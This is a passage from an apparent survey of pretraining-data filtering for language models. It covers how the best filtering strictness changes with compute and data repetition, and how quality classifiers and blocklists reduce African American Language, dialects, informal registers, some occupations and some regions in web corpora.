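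Gao checked this by counting the pages that resembled books. Their share of the corpus held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, a benchmark made from passages in novels, fell at a somewhat higher discard rate. The filter seems to have removed book-like prose because it was unlike the web pages in the reference set. Gao expected the exact turning point to differ between classifiers, and DCLM's results support this, since its classifier still helped when it kept only the top 10%.

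The turning point also depends on compute. BETR's developers trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. With small budgets the strictest filter won, and as compute increased the looser ones overtook it in turn. The researchers summarise the trend as

*F*(*C*) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the best percentage of tokens to keep and *C* is the training compute in FLOPs. The exponent means that ten thousand times as much compute calls for keeping ten times as much text. They describe the best rate as rising from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 30% at 10²³. Those are the nearest rates they tested, and the formula itself gives 4% and 22%. The upper end also relies on extrapolation, because the runs behind the fitted curves stopped at 6 × 10²¹.

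DCLM's threshold fits this pattern. Li and colleagues chose to keep 10% after experiments that used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, for which the formula gives 11%. For their final model, which used roughly 10²³ FLOPs, it would give over 20%. Pools and classifiers differ, so the match may be partly luck, but a threshold tuned on small models is probably too strict for big ones. Even in the small experiments, keeping 15% did just as well as keeping 10% across all 53 of DCLM's tasks (21.5 against 21.4).

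The formula assumes that a developer with more compute divides it between a larger model and more text in the most efficient way. But many developers train a fairly small model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. In BETR's experiments with a fixed model size, the best filter loosened much more slowly as the number of training tokens grew.

### Running out of filtered pages

BETR's formula comes from experiments in which models trained on each page only once. A developer with a large compute budget may not be able to do that with filtered text, since the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only about 630 billion tokens and production models commonly train on 15 trillion or more. The developer would then have to repeat the best pages or include worse ones.

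Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this choice for models that match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, they compared using everything with using the 10% that a popular filter selects. When training covered 128 million examples, the filtered data was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, the unfiltered data took the lead. They model the value of an example as decaying with each repeat:

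*b*(*k*) = *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

where *b* measures how useful the example is at first, *k* is the number of times the model has already seen it, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its usefulness. Once the best examples have decayed far enough, a fresh example of lower quality is worth more. The authors concluded that nobody can choose a filter sensibly without knowing the compute budget.

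Training text seems to stay useful through a fair amount of repetition. A 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and others suggested that returns start to diminish after about four passes. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models for ten passes over text chosen by DCLM's classifier, and for one pass over the RefinedWeb-style text it was chosen from, which is ten times larger. Ten passes over the filtered text produced better models at every compute budget they tried.

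The result depended on increasing weight decay, a training setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it harder for the model to memorise particular pages. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes gave an average score of 0.489 at the usual setting and 0.523 with weight decay doubled. A single pass over ten times as much text of the same filtered quality gave 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score. Fang and colleagues expect the advantage to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, when a few passes over the larger corpus would probably be better.

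Results are similar for German, which has less text available. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained on a filtered subset for well over four passes still outperformed models trained on new, randomly chosen pages.

The limit may be lower for mixture-of-experts models, the kind most large developers now build. Each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a very large model takes less compute to train. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that small conventional models could take about eight passes over the same data, while repetition began to harm mixture-of-experts models at four passes, and they performed worse than the conventional ones at 32. Because DCLM's full pipeline shrinks its pool by a factor of more than 40, they also compared 32 passes over filtered text with one pass over raw text, and the raw text gave better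 results. They think an intermediate level of filtering would probably beat both. These models used only 80 million parameters per token, and much larger ones might behave differently.

### Training on the whole crawl

All these studies point towards looser filters for larger budgets. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took the idea as far as it goes and tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. For each corpus they looked for the best result at any model size and any length of training:

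*L*\*(*D*) = the minimum, over *M* and *N*, of the loss of a model with *M* parameters trained for *N* steps on corpus *D*.

Training on all of Common Crawl would have taken far more resources than the researchers had, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool. They trained conventional models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples, going over the same text many times.

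On the smallest sample they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

- English pages only, which left 28.2% of the tokens
- pages without too much repetition, 45.3%
- pages with at least two common English words, 50.4%
- the full set of RefinedWeb-style rules, 13%
- DCLM's complete pipeline with its quality classifier, 2.1%

Of the six versions of the text, the raw one gave the worst results when models were trained with little compute and the best when they were trained with a great deal. It became the best only for models with at least 330 million parameters. The smallest model, with 15 million, showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on the four versions with looser filtering. The raw sample was mostly not in English and the test texts were all English, so the large models must have learned to predict English at least as well despite the non-English text.

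DCLM's pipeline keeps 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or about 14 million, which is so little for a model with a billion parameters that the comparison seems unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million DCLM tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and the model trained on raw text still did better.

They then deliberately added junk, either made-up words of three to eight random letters or real web pages from outside the sample with all their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the damage from the made-up words shrank towards zero. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on around 11 billion tokens, did better with scrambled pages than without, except when the scrambled text was eight times the size of the sample. The researchers expect the model in that case to catch up with more training. A scrambled page still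 shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "Paris" is related to "France".

Their explanation is that a large model can store what it learns from junk separately from what it learns from good text, while in a small model, storing one leaves less room for the other. They prove that something similar happens in a much simpler mathematical model, which suggests but does not show that language models work the same way.

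Text that looks normal and states falsehoods is another matter, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to do harm at any size. In a second simplified model, where the prediction is a vote among similar training examples, they show that a filter improves an answer only if

(share of wrong-answer text kept) / (share of right-answer text kept) < 1.

A filter that scores pages on style could easily fail this test, because false claims can be well written. A very strict filter could fail it by discarding nearly every page on an obscure subject. To estimate how common the problem is, they searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and results for the other three reported subjects were similar or better. All four subjects have rare keywords and few active disputes,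 so the figures may overstate the accuracy of the web as a whole.

### From a small sample to Common Crawl

Raw text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the sample is larger. With a one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook the best result from the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over the 10-billion-token sample. Raw text overtook sooner with larger models, and with an 80-million-parameter model it never did so on the largest sample.

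Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for raw text to outperform filtered text with the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They got about 10³⁰ FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool.

They put the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, based on xAI's 2025 documentation for Grok 4. The largest runs in late 2026 may be bigger, but 10³⁰ FLOPs is 2,000 times that figure. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, and at the same pace runs would reach 10³⁰ a little over two years later. Under the first assumption, the formula for compute implies that a 10³⁰-FLOP run would need a model of about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over Common Crawl. Under the second, it would need a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

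This is a long extrapolation, since the samples differ in size by a factor of 15 and the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. It compares raw text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's basic rules, because the team tested the other four filters only on the smallest sample. It therefore provides little evidence about when a developer should drop the quality classifier, the step that removes most of the readable English.

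BETR's formula is more relevant to that step, since its pools had already gone through basic cleaning. Extrapolated to larger runs, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is less than the largest runs already use. That number is a rough estimate, because the study warns that the curve may change shape as it nears 100%, and developers who train small models for a long time should loosen their filters more slowly. The two results are compatible, because the last round of filtering may stop helping at much lower compute than the removal of spam and gibberish does.

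At first sight, DCLM's results suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that scores at small scale predicted scores at 7 billion parameters very well. The correlation was 0.838 for models with 400 million parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. If rankings carry over this reliably, a filter that wins in a small experiment should also win in a large one.

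DCLM's competition increases compute by enlarging the pool along with the model, while Mohri and colleagues kept the sample fixed and trained models on it for up to about 150 passes. DCLM's smallest models train on 8.2 billion tokens from a pool of 469 billion, and its 7-billion-parameter models train on 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion. In both cases the training tokens equal about 1.75% of the pool, and even DCLM's strict pipeline keeps roughly that much, so hardly any text has to repeat. DCLM's rankings hold while there is plenty of good text left to find, which is no longer the case for a developer who has already used most of the web.

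Mohri and colleagues also measured success differently. They mainly report the average loss on the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model. The first two are filtered and the third is synthetic, so nearly all of the text is tidy English. This strengthens their result in one way, because models trained on raw text did better even on the kind of writing that filters keep. They also ran three benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and one on social situations, and saw roughly the same trends with much more noise. But the models were too small for a useful test on MMLU, where classifiers help most, and the team left out the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also did not measure how well the models handled chat messages, informal posts or any dialect, where raw text would add the most.

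## What filters do to African American Language and other dialects

Some of the clearest evidence on dialect concerns a very crude filter, C4's word blocklist, because anyone can rebuild the corpus without the list and see which pages it removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, presumably because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

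The list was first used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. To see what it did to a training corpus, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 randomly chosen removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science and medicine, or with law and politics.

They also searched for words that identify people by gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to have been removed. In a sample of 50 documents containing "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage, so the blocklist was removing some writing because of its subject, regardless of dialect.

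To identify dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and others had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The detector learned which words are typical of which groups by combining those locations with US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates the probability that a text is in African American Language (AAL), Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English or something else. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable category. The blocklist removed 42% of the AAL documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2% of the white-aligned ones and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished C4, 97.8% of documents were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAL.

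A blocklist checks only for listed words, so it must have removed these pages for their vocabulary rather than their grammar. One listed word is a reclaimed slur, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Quality classifiers respond to much more of a page than a few banned words, so they could affect a dialect more broadly.

### AAL in twelve corpora

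Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same detector over 12 mostly English corpora. They contrast AAL with White Mainstream English (WME), their name for the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. The table shows some of their results, including C4 with and without its blocklist. It gives margins of error for corpora so large that the team examined only a 250-gigabyte sample.

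| Corpus | How developers selected pages | Documents flagged as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | very light filtering | 0.18% (± 0.09) |
| RefinedWeb | heuristic rules | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | heuristic rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | heuristic rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | heuristic rules | 0.03% (± 0.005) |
| DCLM | rules and word-pair classifier | 0.01% (± 0.004) |
| RedPajama | classifier for Wikipedia-like text | 0.007% |
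| FineWeb-Edu | rules and educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The share tends to fall as filtering gets stricter, but the corpora differ in other ways too. RefinedWeb's share is four times FineWeb's, although neither used a quality classifier, and the reason is unclear. The RedPajama-v2 figure is especially uncertain because its margin of error is half the size of the estimate, and the raw counts printed beside it give a different figure, 0.39%.

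Two pairs of corpora allow a fairer comparison because the corpora in each pair differ by a single filter. In C4, the blocklist cut the number of flagged documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, close to Dodge's figure. The flagged share fell from 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so a flagged page was about one thirty-third as likely to survive as an average page.

That is a far bigger effect than in the earlier bell-curve example, where a page from the group was 37% as likely as the average page to pass a 10% threshold. With the same curves, a ratio of 33 would need a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

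The margin of error from sampling FineWeb puts the ratio between about 28 and 39. Subject matter is a more serious complication. When Deas and colleagues looked up the web addresses of C4's flagged pages in a directory of popular sites, only 5% were listed, and most of those belonged to entertainment sites. FineWeb-Edu's classifier removes entertainment pages in every dialect, so part of the 33-fold fall must reflect what the pages were about. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

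### How far to trust the detector

The ratio also depends on whether flagged pages are really in AAL. Deas and colleagues checked this with three annotators, all native AAL speakers who had studied linguistics or language technology. Between them, the annotators rated 1,054 texts from C4 and mostly agreed on which ones contained features of AAL.

| Detector's confidence that a text is AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
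|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of documents, the figure is about 42%. The detector was least reliable at its highest confidence scores. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The detector was trained on tweets, where a name like Lil Wayne is a fair clue to the dialect, so it could flag a page that contained only such names and no grammar. It also flagged a passage in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some spellings with AAL.

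These five bands cover only about 60,000 of C4's 281,000 flagged documents. The annotators rated none of the others, for which the detector's confidence was below 50%. Neither study estimates how much AAL the detector misses, which could be a lot where people write it in mostly standard spelling.

These errors could make the ratio of 33 too high or too low. If the same proportion of flagged pages were false alarms in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the errors would cancel. But an educational classifier probably removes lists of rappers' names even more readily than real AAL, which would make 33 too high. The few flagged pages left in FineWeb-Edu might also include lessons that merely quote AAL, or more Hawaiian Creole, which would make it too low. The annotators read only C4, so there is no way to check. A large fall in AAL's share still seems very likely, but 33 is only a rough estimate of its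 size.

### Sixteen filters compared

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, including DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, a perplexity filter, language and toxicity filters, and methods that prompt a large language model to rate each page. They took the pages in RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, added an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be WME, and compared the two groups' average scores. Thirteen of the 16 filters favoured the WME pages.

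Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their model of good writing. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia will mainly preserve Standard American English in a neutral third person. That prediction is sensible, so the result is surprising. One possible explanation is that many of the flagged pages were about musicians, whose names also appear often in Wikipedia articles.

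The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. By requiring 80% confidence, the researchers drew on the detector's two least reliable bands, in which annotators had found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts, so much of the text labeled AAL may not have been AAL. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter than the WME pages, which could have affected their scores, since Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier can learn to score pages by length. The test compared only average scores, not the share of pages that would pass a threshold.

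A second test avoided the detector's errors on web pages by using AAL from known sources. Deas and colleagues gave the filters transcripts of conversations from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, along with hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Most of the filters evidently rate everyday spoken AAL above the forms that are common online. However, the test had no matching conversations in WME, so it cannot show whether a filter would penalise a speaker for the dialect alone.

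### What the surviving text is like

Conversations of this kind are rare on the web, and a filter cannot keep pages that the crawler never found. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources affects AAL's share more than the choice of filter. Their figures give this some support. Even lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has fewer than four flagged documents per thousand on the more generous count, so a developer who stopped using quality classifiers would still have very little AAL.

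The AAL in C4 is often a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the flagged documents share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because the comparison missed altered spellings. Lyrics are part of the culture of many AAL speakers, but they are written to be performed, and the training data doesn't label them as songs.

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of AAL were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies' social media accounts, which used the dialect to sell things, or from forum users who exaggerated it. Because the detector also made errors, only about a fifth of the texts it flagged with over 50% confidence were AAL that a native speaker seemed to have written.

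The annotators also judged 29% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed on either judgement, so the percentages mean little by themselves. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist, which suggests that the blocklist does remove some of the material its users wanted to exclude.

The blocklist also changes which features of the dialect a model is trained on. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical constructions, and the blocklist made every one rarer. The zero copula, which leaves out "is" or "are" as in "he running", was the most frequent before filtering and much less prominent afterward. Speakers from different regions and social classes use these constructions to different degrees, so the researchers think the filter may affect some AAL speakers more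 than others.

### What the loss does to models

A model trained on less AAL should be worse at predicting it. The most direct test is the comparison mentioned earlier between the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models. The texts used in that comparison included two sets of tweets from Blodgett's project.

| Tweets | Perplexity of FineWeb model | Perplexity of FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| AAL | 246.9 | 575.1 |
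| White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |

The educational filter more than doubled perplexity on AAL tweets and nearly doubled it on white-aligned tweets, but raised it by only a quarter on Reddit posts. The filter evidently hurt performance badly on tweets as a register, regardless of who wrote them.

Taking logarithms separates the two effects, since the logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error per token. The filter increased this error by

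- ln(575.1 / 246.9) = 0.85 on AAL tweets
- ln(192.4 / 98.5) = 0.67 on white-aligned tweets.

The educational filter widened the gap between AAL and white-aligned tweets from 0.92 to 1.10. Only that increase of 0.18 is specific to the dialect, since about four fifths of the damage to AAL tweets also occurred on white-aligned ones.

Some of that earlier gap may not come from training data. The sets contain different tweets, and the AAL ones could be harder to predict, for example because their spelling varies more. FineWeb's language filter and heuristic rules may also have removed AAL. The comparison isolates only the last filter, which accounts for a fairly small part of the gap between the dialects.

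Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of what users notice. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether current models solve problems less well in AAL. The main test was ReDial, a benchmark of 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both AAL and standard American English. All eight models did worse in AAL, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, whether or not they reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0% and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 55.9% to 50.2%. In a further comparison, AAL lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, while random typing errors and machine translation into other languages lowered them by at most 1.2.

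Yang then looked for the source of the gap by testing each stage of a model's development:

- **Tokenization.** AAL text takes slightly more tokens, by about 0.07 per word. When Yang forced nine models to read single characters instead, the accuracy gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four.
- **Pretraining.** Nine models that had been through pretraining alone had an average prediction error 0.56 per token higher on problems in AAL. Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's parameters if it were used for further training. Two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, produced changes less alike (0.35 on a scale where 1 is identical) than two unrelated problems in standard English did (0.57). Randomly deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect as the change of dialect.
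- **Post-training.** Developers use reward models to score answers during later training. Eight of ten such models scored the two dialects differently, but the preference was small and changed with the task. They leaned towards standard English in programming and towards AAL in planning.
- **Inference.** When the finished models read a problem in AAL, they were less certain at each step about what the next token would be.

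Yang concludes that dialect penalties build up across the whole process. The reward model results fit this conclusion least well, because the preference changes direction instead of steadily penalizing dialect. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when in training the gaps arise. The experiments therefore cannot show that filtering caused the gaps.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch variety with roots in several ethnic communities, does associate filters' removal of non-standard text with models' weaker performance on it. The association is plausible, but it rests on combining separate studies of filters and of models. To settle the question, someone would need to train two models that differ only in their filter and test them on something like ReDial. Until then, FineWeb's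 tweets are the best evidence. They suggest that strict filtering makes models worse at AAL, and that a larger disadvantage already exists before the quality classifier runs.

### Other Englishes and other languages

Research on other varieties of English has focused more on their share of training data than on filters. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces an imbalance towards American English from training data through tokenization to model output. Many regional varieties have little clean text to add. *DiaLLM* (2026), a project to adapt models to different Englishes, drew on 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, which research teams in different countries maintain. After cleaning, it had 19.9 million tokens, while FineWeb-Edu is about 65,000 times larger. Cleaning kept all of the British and Australian text but only 42% of the Indian and 38% of the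 Canadian, because of differences in formatting, transcription and completeness.

Arabic provides more direct evidence on filtering. Its speakers generally use Modern Standard Arabic for writing and formal speech and a regional dialect for everyday conversation. Online, they often write the dialects in Latin letters (Arabizi). Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite*, deliberately filtered out dialect to build a model for the standard variety. They trained a classifier on 70,000 hand-labelled samples and kept only pages it classified as Modern Standard Arabic. This cut the corpus by 15%, from 325 billion tokens to 275 billion.

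An earlier rule in the same pipeline required at least 70% of a page's characters to be Arabic, which excluded every page written wholly in Arabizi, regardless of quality. Boukhalfa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also removes standard Arabic with many Latin-script terms, such as technical writing. Their full pipeline raised a model's average on four Arabic benchmarks by 3.5 points over raw web text. They did not test the dialect step separately, so the gain may come entirely from removing spam, repetition and other poor text.

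The 50 billion tokens that AQL-Lite's dialect filter removed would be valuable to other developers. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic models, the developers assembled a special collection of about 600 million tokens of dialect text in 17 variants, which made up 0.1% of their Arabic corpus. The AQL-Lite filter removed more than 80 times as much, although some of that must be mixed or misclassified text.

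*Jais 3* (2026), which describes the next generation of Jais models, warns that rules tuned on English web pages "silently discard large amounts of valid Arabic". Its developers set different filters for each source but still ran out of natural text. About 16% of the material in their main Arabic training run is translated or synthetic Arabizi, and their parallel dialect text consists of English conversations that a language model translated. This gives the model far more dialect text than the web would have supplied, but the quality of that text depends on how well the translating model knows the dialects.

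## Which registers, occupations and places filters favour

People who write standard English still differ in what they write about, how formally they write and where they live. Two large studies tested whether filters treat such writers differently. Gururangan and colleagues used American school newspapers, and Lucy and colleagues used websites where the owners describe themselves. Both tested quality classifiers older than FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's.

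### GPT-3's filter and school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's published description. Their reference set had equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, which is a corpus of pages linked from Reddit. The negative examples were random pages from Common Crawl. Only 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its documents, and the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* contribute the most.

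To see whose writing the classifier scored highest, the researchers needed texts of the same kind from many places. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers had published online between 2010 and 2019, and used each school's address to look up census figures for the area. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only schools that used a particular website template, and the census figures describe neighbourhoods and counties, not the students who wrote the articles.

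The classifier gives each article a score from 0 to 1. An interview with a graduating student, whose advice to younger students included drinking lots of coffee, scored 0.001. A report on the American football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertising campaign scored 0.99.

These two articles differ in both subject and style. To separate the effects of subject and style, Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, estimating how much the score changes with one feature when the others stay the same. An article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. A first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", lowered the score by 5 points, while third-person pronouns made no clear difference. The pronoun effect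 is one of register, so if two students reviewed the same film at the same length, the one who wrote "I" would tend to score lower.

The researchers then compared the average scores of 968 schools for which they had enough data. Scores were higher where more adults had degrees (a correlation of 0.30) and where homes cost more (0.27). They were lower in more rural counties (−0.30) and in counties where more people voted Republican in the 2016 presidential election (−0.33).

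These characteristics overlap a good deal, so the researchers ran a second regression to estimate each one's effect separately. Their main model left out voting. The table applies that model's estimates to two invented schools, one large, urban and well-off and the other small, rural and poorer.

| Characteristic | Urban school | Rural school | Urban school's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county | 0% | 80% | 5.5 points |
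| Adults with a degree | 60% | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Median home value | $600,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 points |
| Number of students | 2,000 | 500 | 1.2 points |

Each effect is modest, but such differences often occur together, and here they add up to 11 points. The model explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Adding the racial make-up of each school changed little, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

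This model also left out topic, pronouns and length. Articles from rural schools may score lower because they are shorter or less often about national politics, not because students there write differently about the same topics. The study doesn't report how many articles GPT-3's filter would have removed, and that filter kept some low-scoring pages at random.

In an alternative model that included voting, a Republican vote share 30 points higher was associated with a score 3.4 points lower. Rural share and home values were no longer significant, and the model explained slightly more of the variation (16%). Gururangan and colleagues preferred the model without voting because they found wealth and geography a more plausible influence on students' writing than their parents' politics. That is reasonable, but the data cannot show whether it is correct. The vote share also describes a county rather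 than the opinions in its school newspapers, so the correlation is not evidence that the filter removes conservative views.

### Reliable news, good essays and prize-winning books

A developer might accept some of these differences if higher-scoring text were also better written. Gururangan and colleagues checked the score against three other standards of quality.

A quality filter scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, and with so many articles, any real difference is probably small. A false story that Germany was starving its unvaccinated residents to death scored 0.93, probably because it was written like news.

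The next test used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The researchers note that the travel question tends to draw out personal experiences. That cannot be the whole explanation, since essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged only 0.04.

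Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels did fairly well, but poetry and plays scored lower, below a collection of self-published novels. Many of the prize-winners came from the same large collection of books that supplied part of the reference set. That collection included some poetry, but this evidently did not lead the classifier to score poetry highly.

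Gururangan and colleagues' results count against treating the quality score as a general measure of good writing. However, a filter meant to remove spam does not have to score good poems highly, and the researchers accept that literary prizes and exam grades have their own biases. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

School newspapers are a small and unusual part of the web. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much wider range of writers by using the pages on which website owners introduce themselves. They found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an address containing a phrase such as "about-me" or "about-us". They used each introduction to learn who ran the site, then applied the filters to one other page chosen at random from the same site.

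They extracted four kinds of information from the introductions:

- **Topic.** They sorted the sites into 50 groups by vocabulary.
- **Type of owner.** A classifier separated individuals from organisations. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations.
- **Occupation or role.** A language model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences picked out statements such as "I am a designer". It found at least one role for 78% of individuals.
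- **Place.** A program matched place names to countries for 63% of the sites. In a hand-checked sample, it named a valid country 91% of the time.

Four of the ten filters were classifiers of the same design as the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, each with a different reference set. The others were a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, Gopher's heuristic rules and four language identifiers. Since developers set different thresholds, the researchers generally looked at which pages would survive if a developer kept only the top 10% of each ranking, and which would be lost if a developer removed only the bottom 10%.

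### Topics and occupations

The classifiers strongly favoured some topics over others, and which ones they favoured depended on the reference set. The table shows the topics and occupations that each classifier favoured most and least. If a classifier favoured no topic or occupation, every percentage would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
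|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3's mix) | news and media (27%); correspondents (38%) | homes (21%); home inspectors (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | news and media (32%); game developers (43%) | property sales (20%); home inspectors (31%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | news and media (28%); correspondents (32%) | blogs (21%); quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia | universities and research (26%); laureates (35%) | cleaning and repairs (22%); wedding planners (21%) |

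Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act like topic filters. The results for occupations fit this conclusion, since journalists mostly have news sites and home inspectors have sites about houses. In occupations that a filter favoured, pages that used more of the occupation's own vocabulary tended to score higher, while in the lowest-scoring occupations such pages scored no higher or scored lower.

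The researchers also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. All four classifiers and the perplexity filter gave somewhat lower scores to less prestigious occupations. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Pay correlated significantly with scores from only two filters, the perplexity filter and Gopher's rules. These correlations don't control for topic, so the filters may be responding to what people in these jobs write about.

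The type of filter mattered as well as the reference set. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter ranked topics quite differently (correlation 0.38). The perplexity filter's rankings were much closer to those of fastText's language identifier (0.86), and both gave low scores to fashion sites and online shops. The researchers read a sample of heavily removed pages and found lists of product names and specifications, often from pages that had probably relied on pictures. Gopher's rules removed 47% of fashion pages and 19% of legal ones, mostly for being too short.

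### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although they had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors and professional writers. With GPT-3's mix as the reference set, 15% of individuals' pages reached the top 10%, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. Gopher's rules removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organisations'.

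Organisations' pages scored lower than individuals' partly because organisations run most of the sites that sell things, and those sites scored badly. But individuals' pages also scored higher within most topics, with every classifier except the one trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained fewer of the common English words that Gopher's rules check for.

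This result and the penalty for "I" and "you" in school newspapers can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because length and repetition also affect scores and companies often address their customers as "you". The individuals in this study have their own websites, and many are photographers, therapists or consultants promoting their work, so the result provides little evidence about casual writing in forums or comment sections.

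The advantage was concentrated at the top of the ranking. With GPT-3's mix, about 9% of individuals' pages and 10% of organisations' pages fell into the bottom 10%, so removing only that bottom 10% would have affected the two groups almost equally.

### Places

Language identification removed English pages from some regions more than others. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from a site in Northern Europe. Subject matter explains some of this gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, a topic that scores poorly everywhere.

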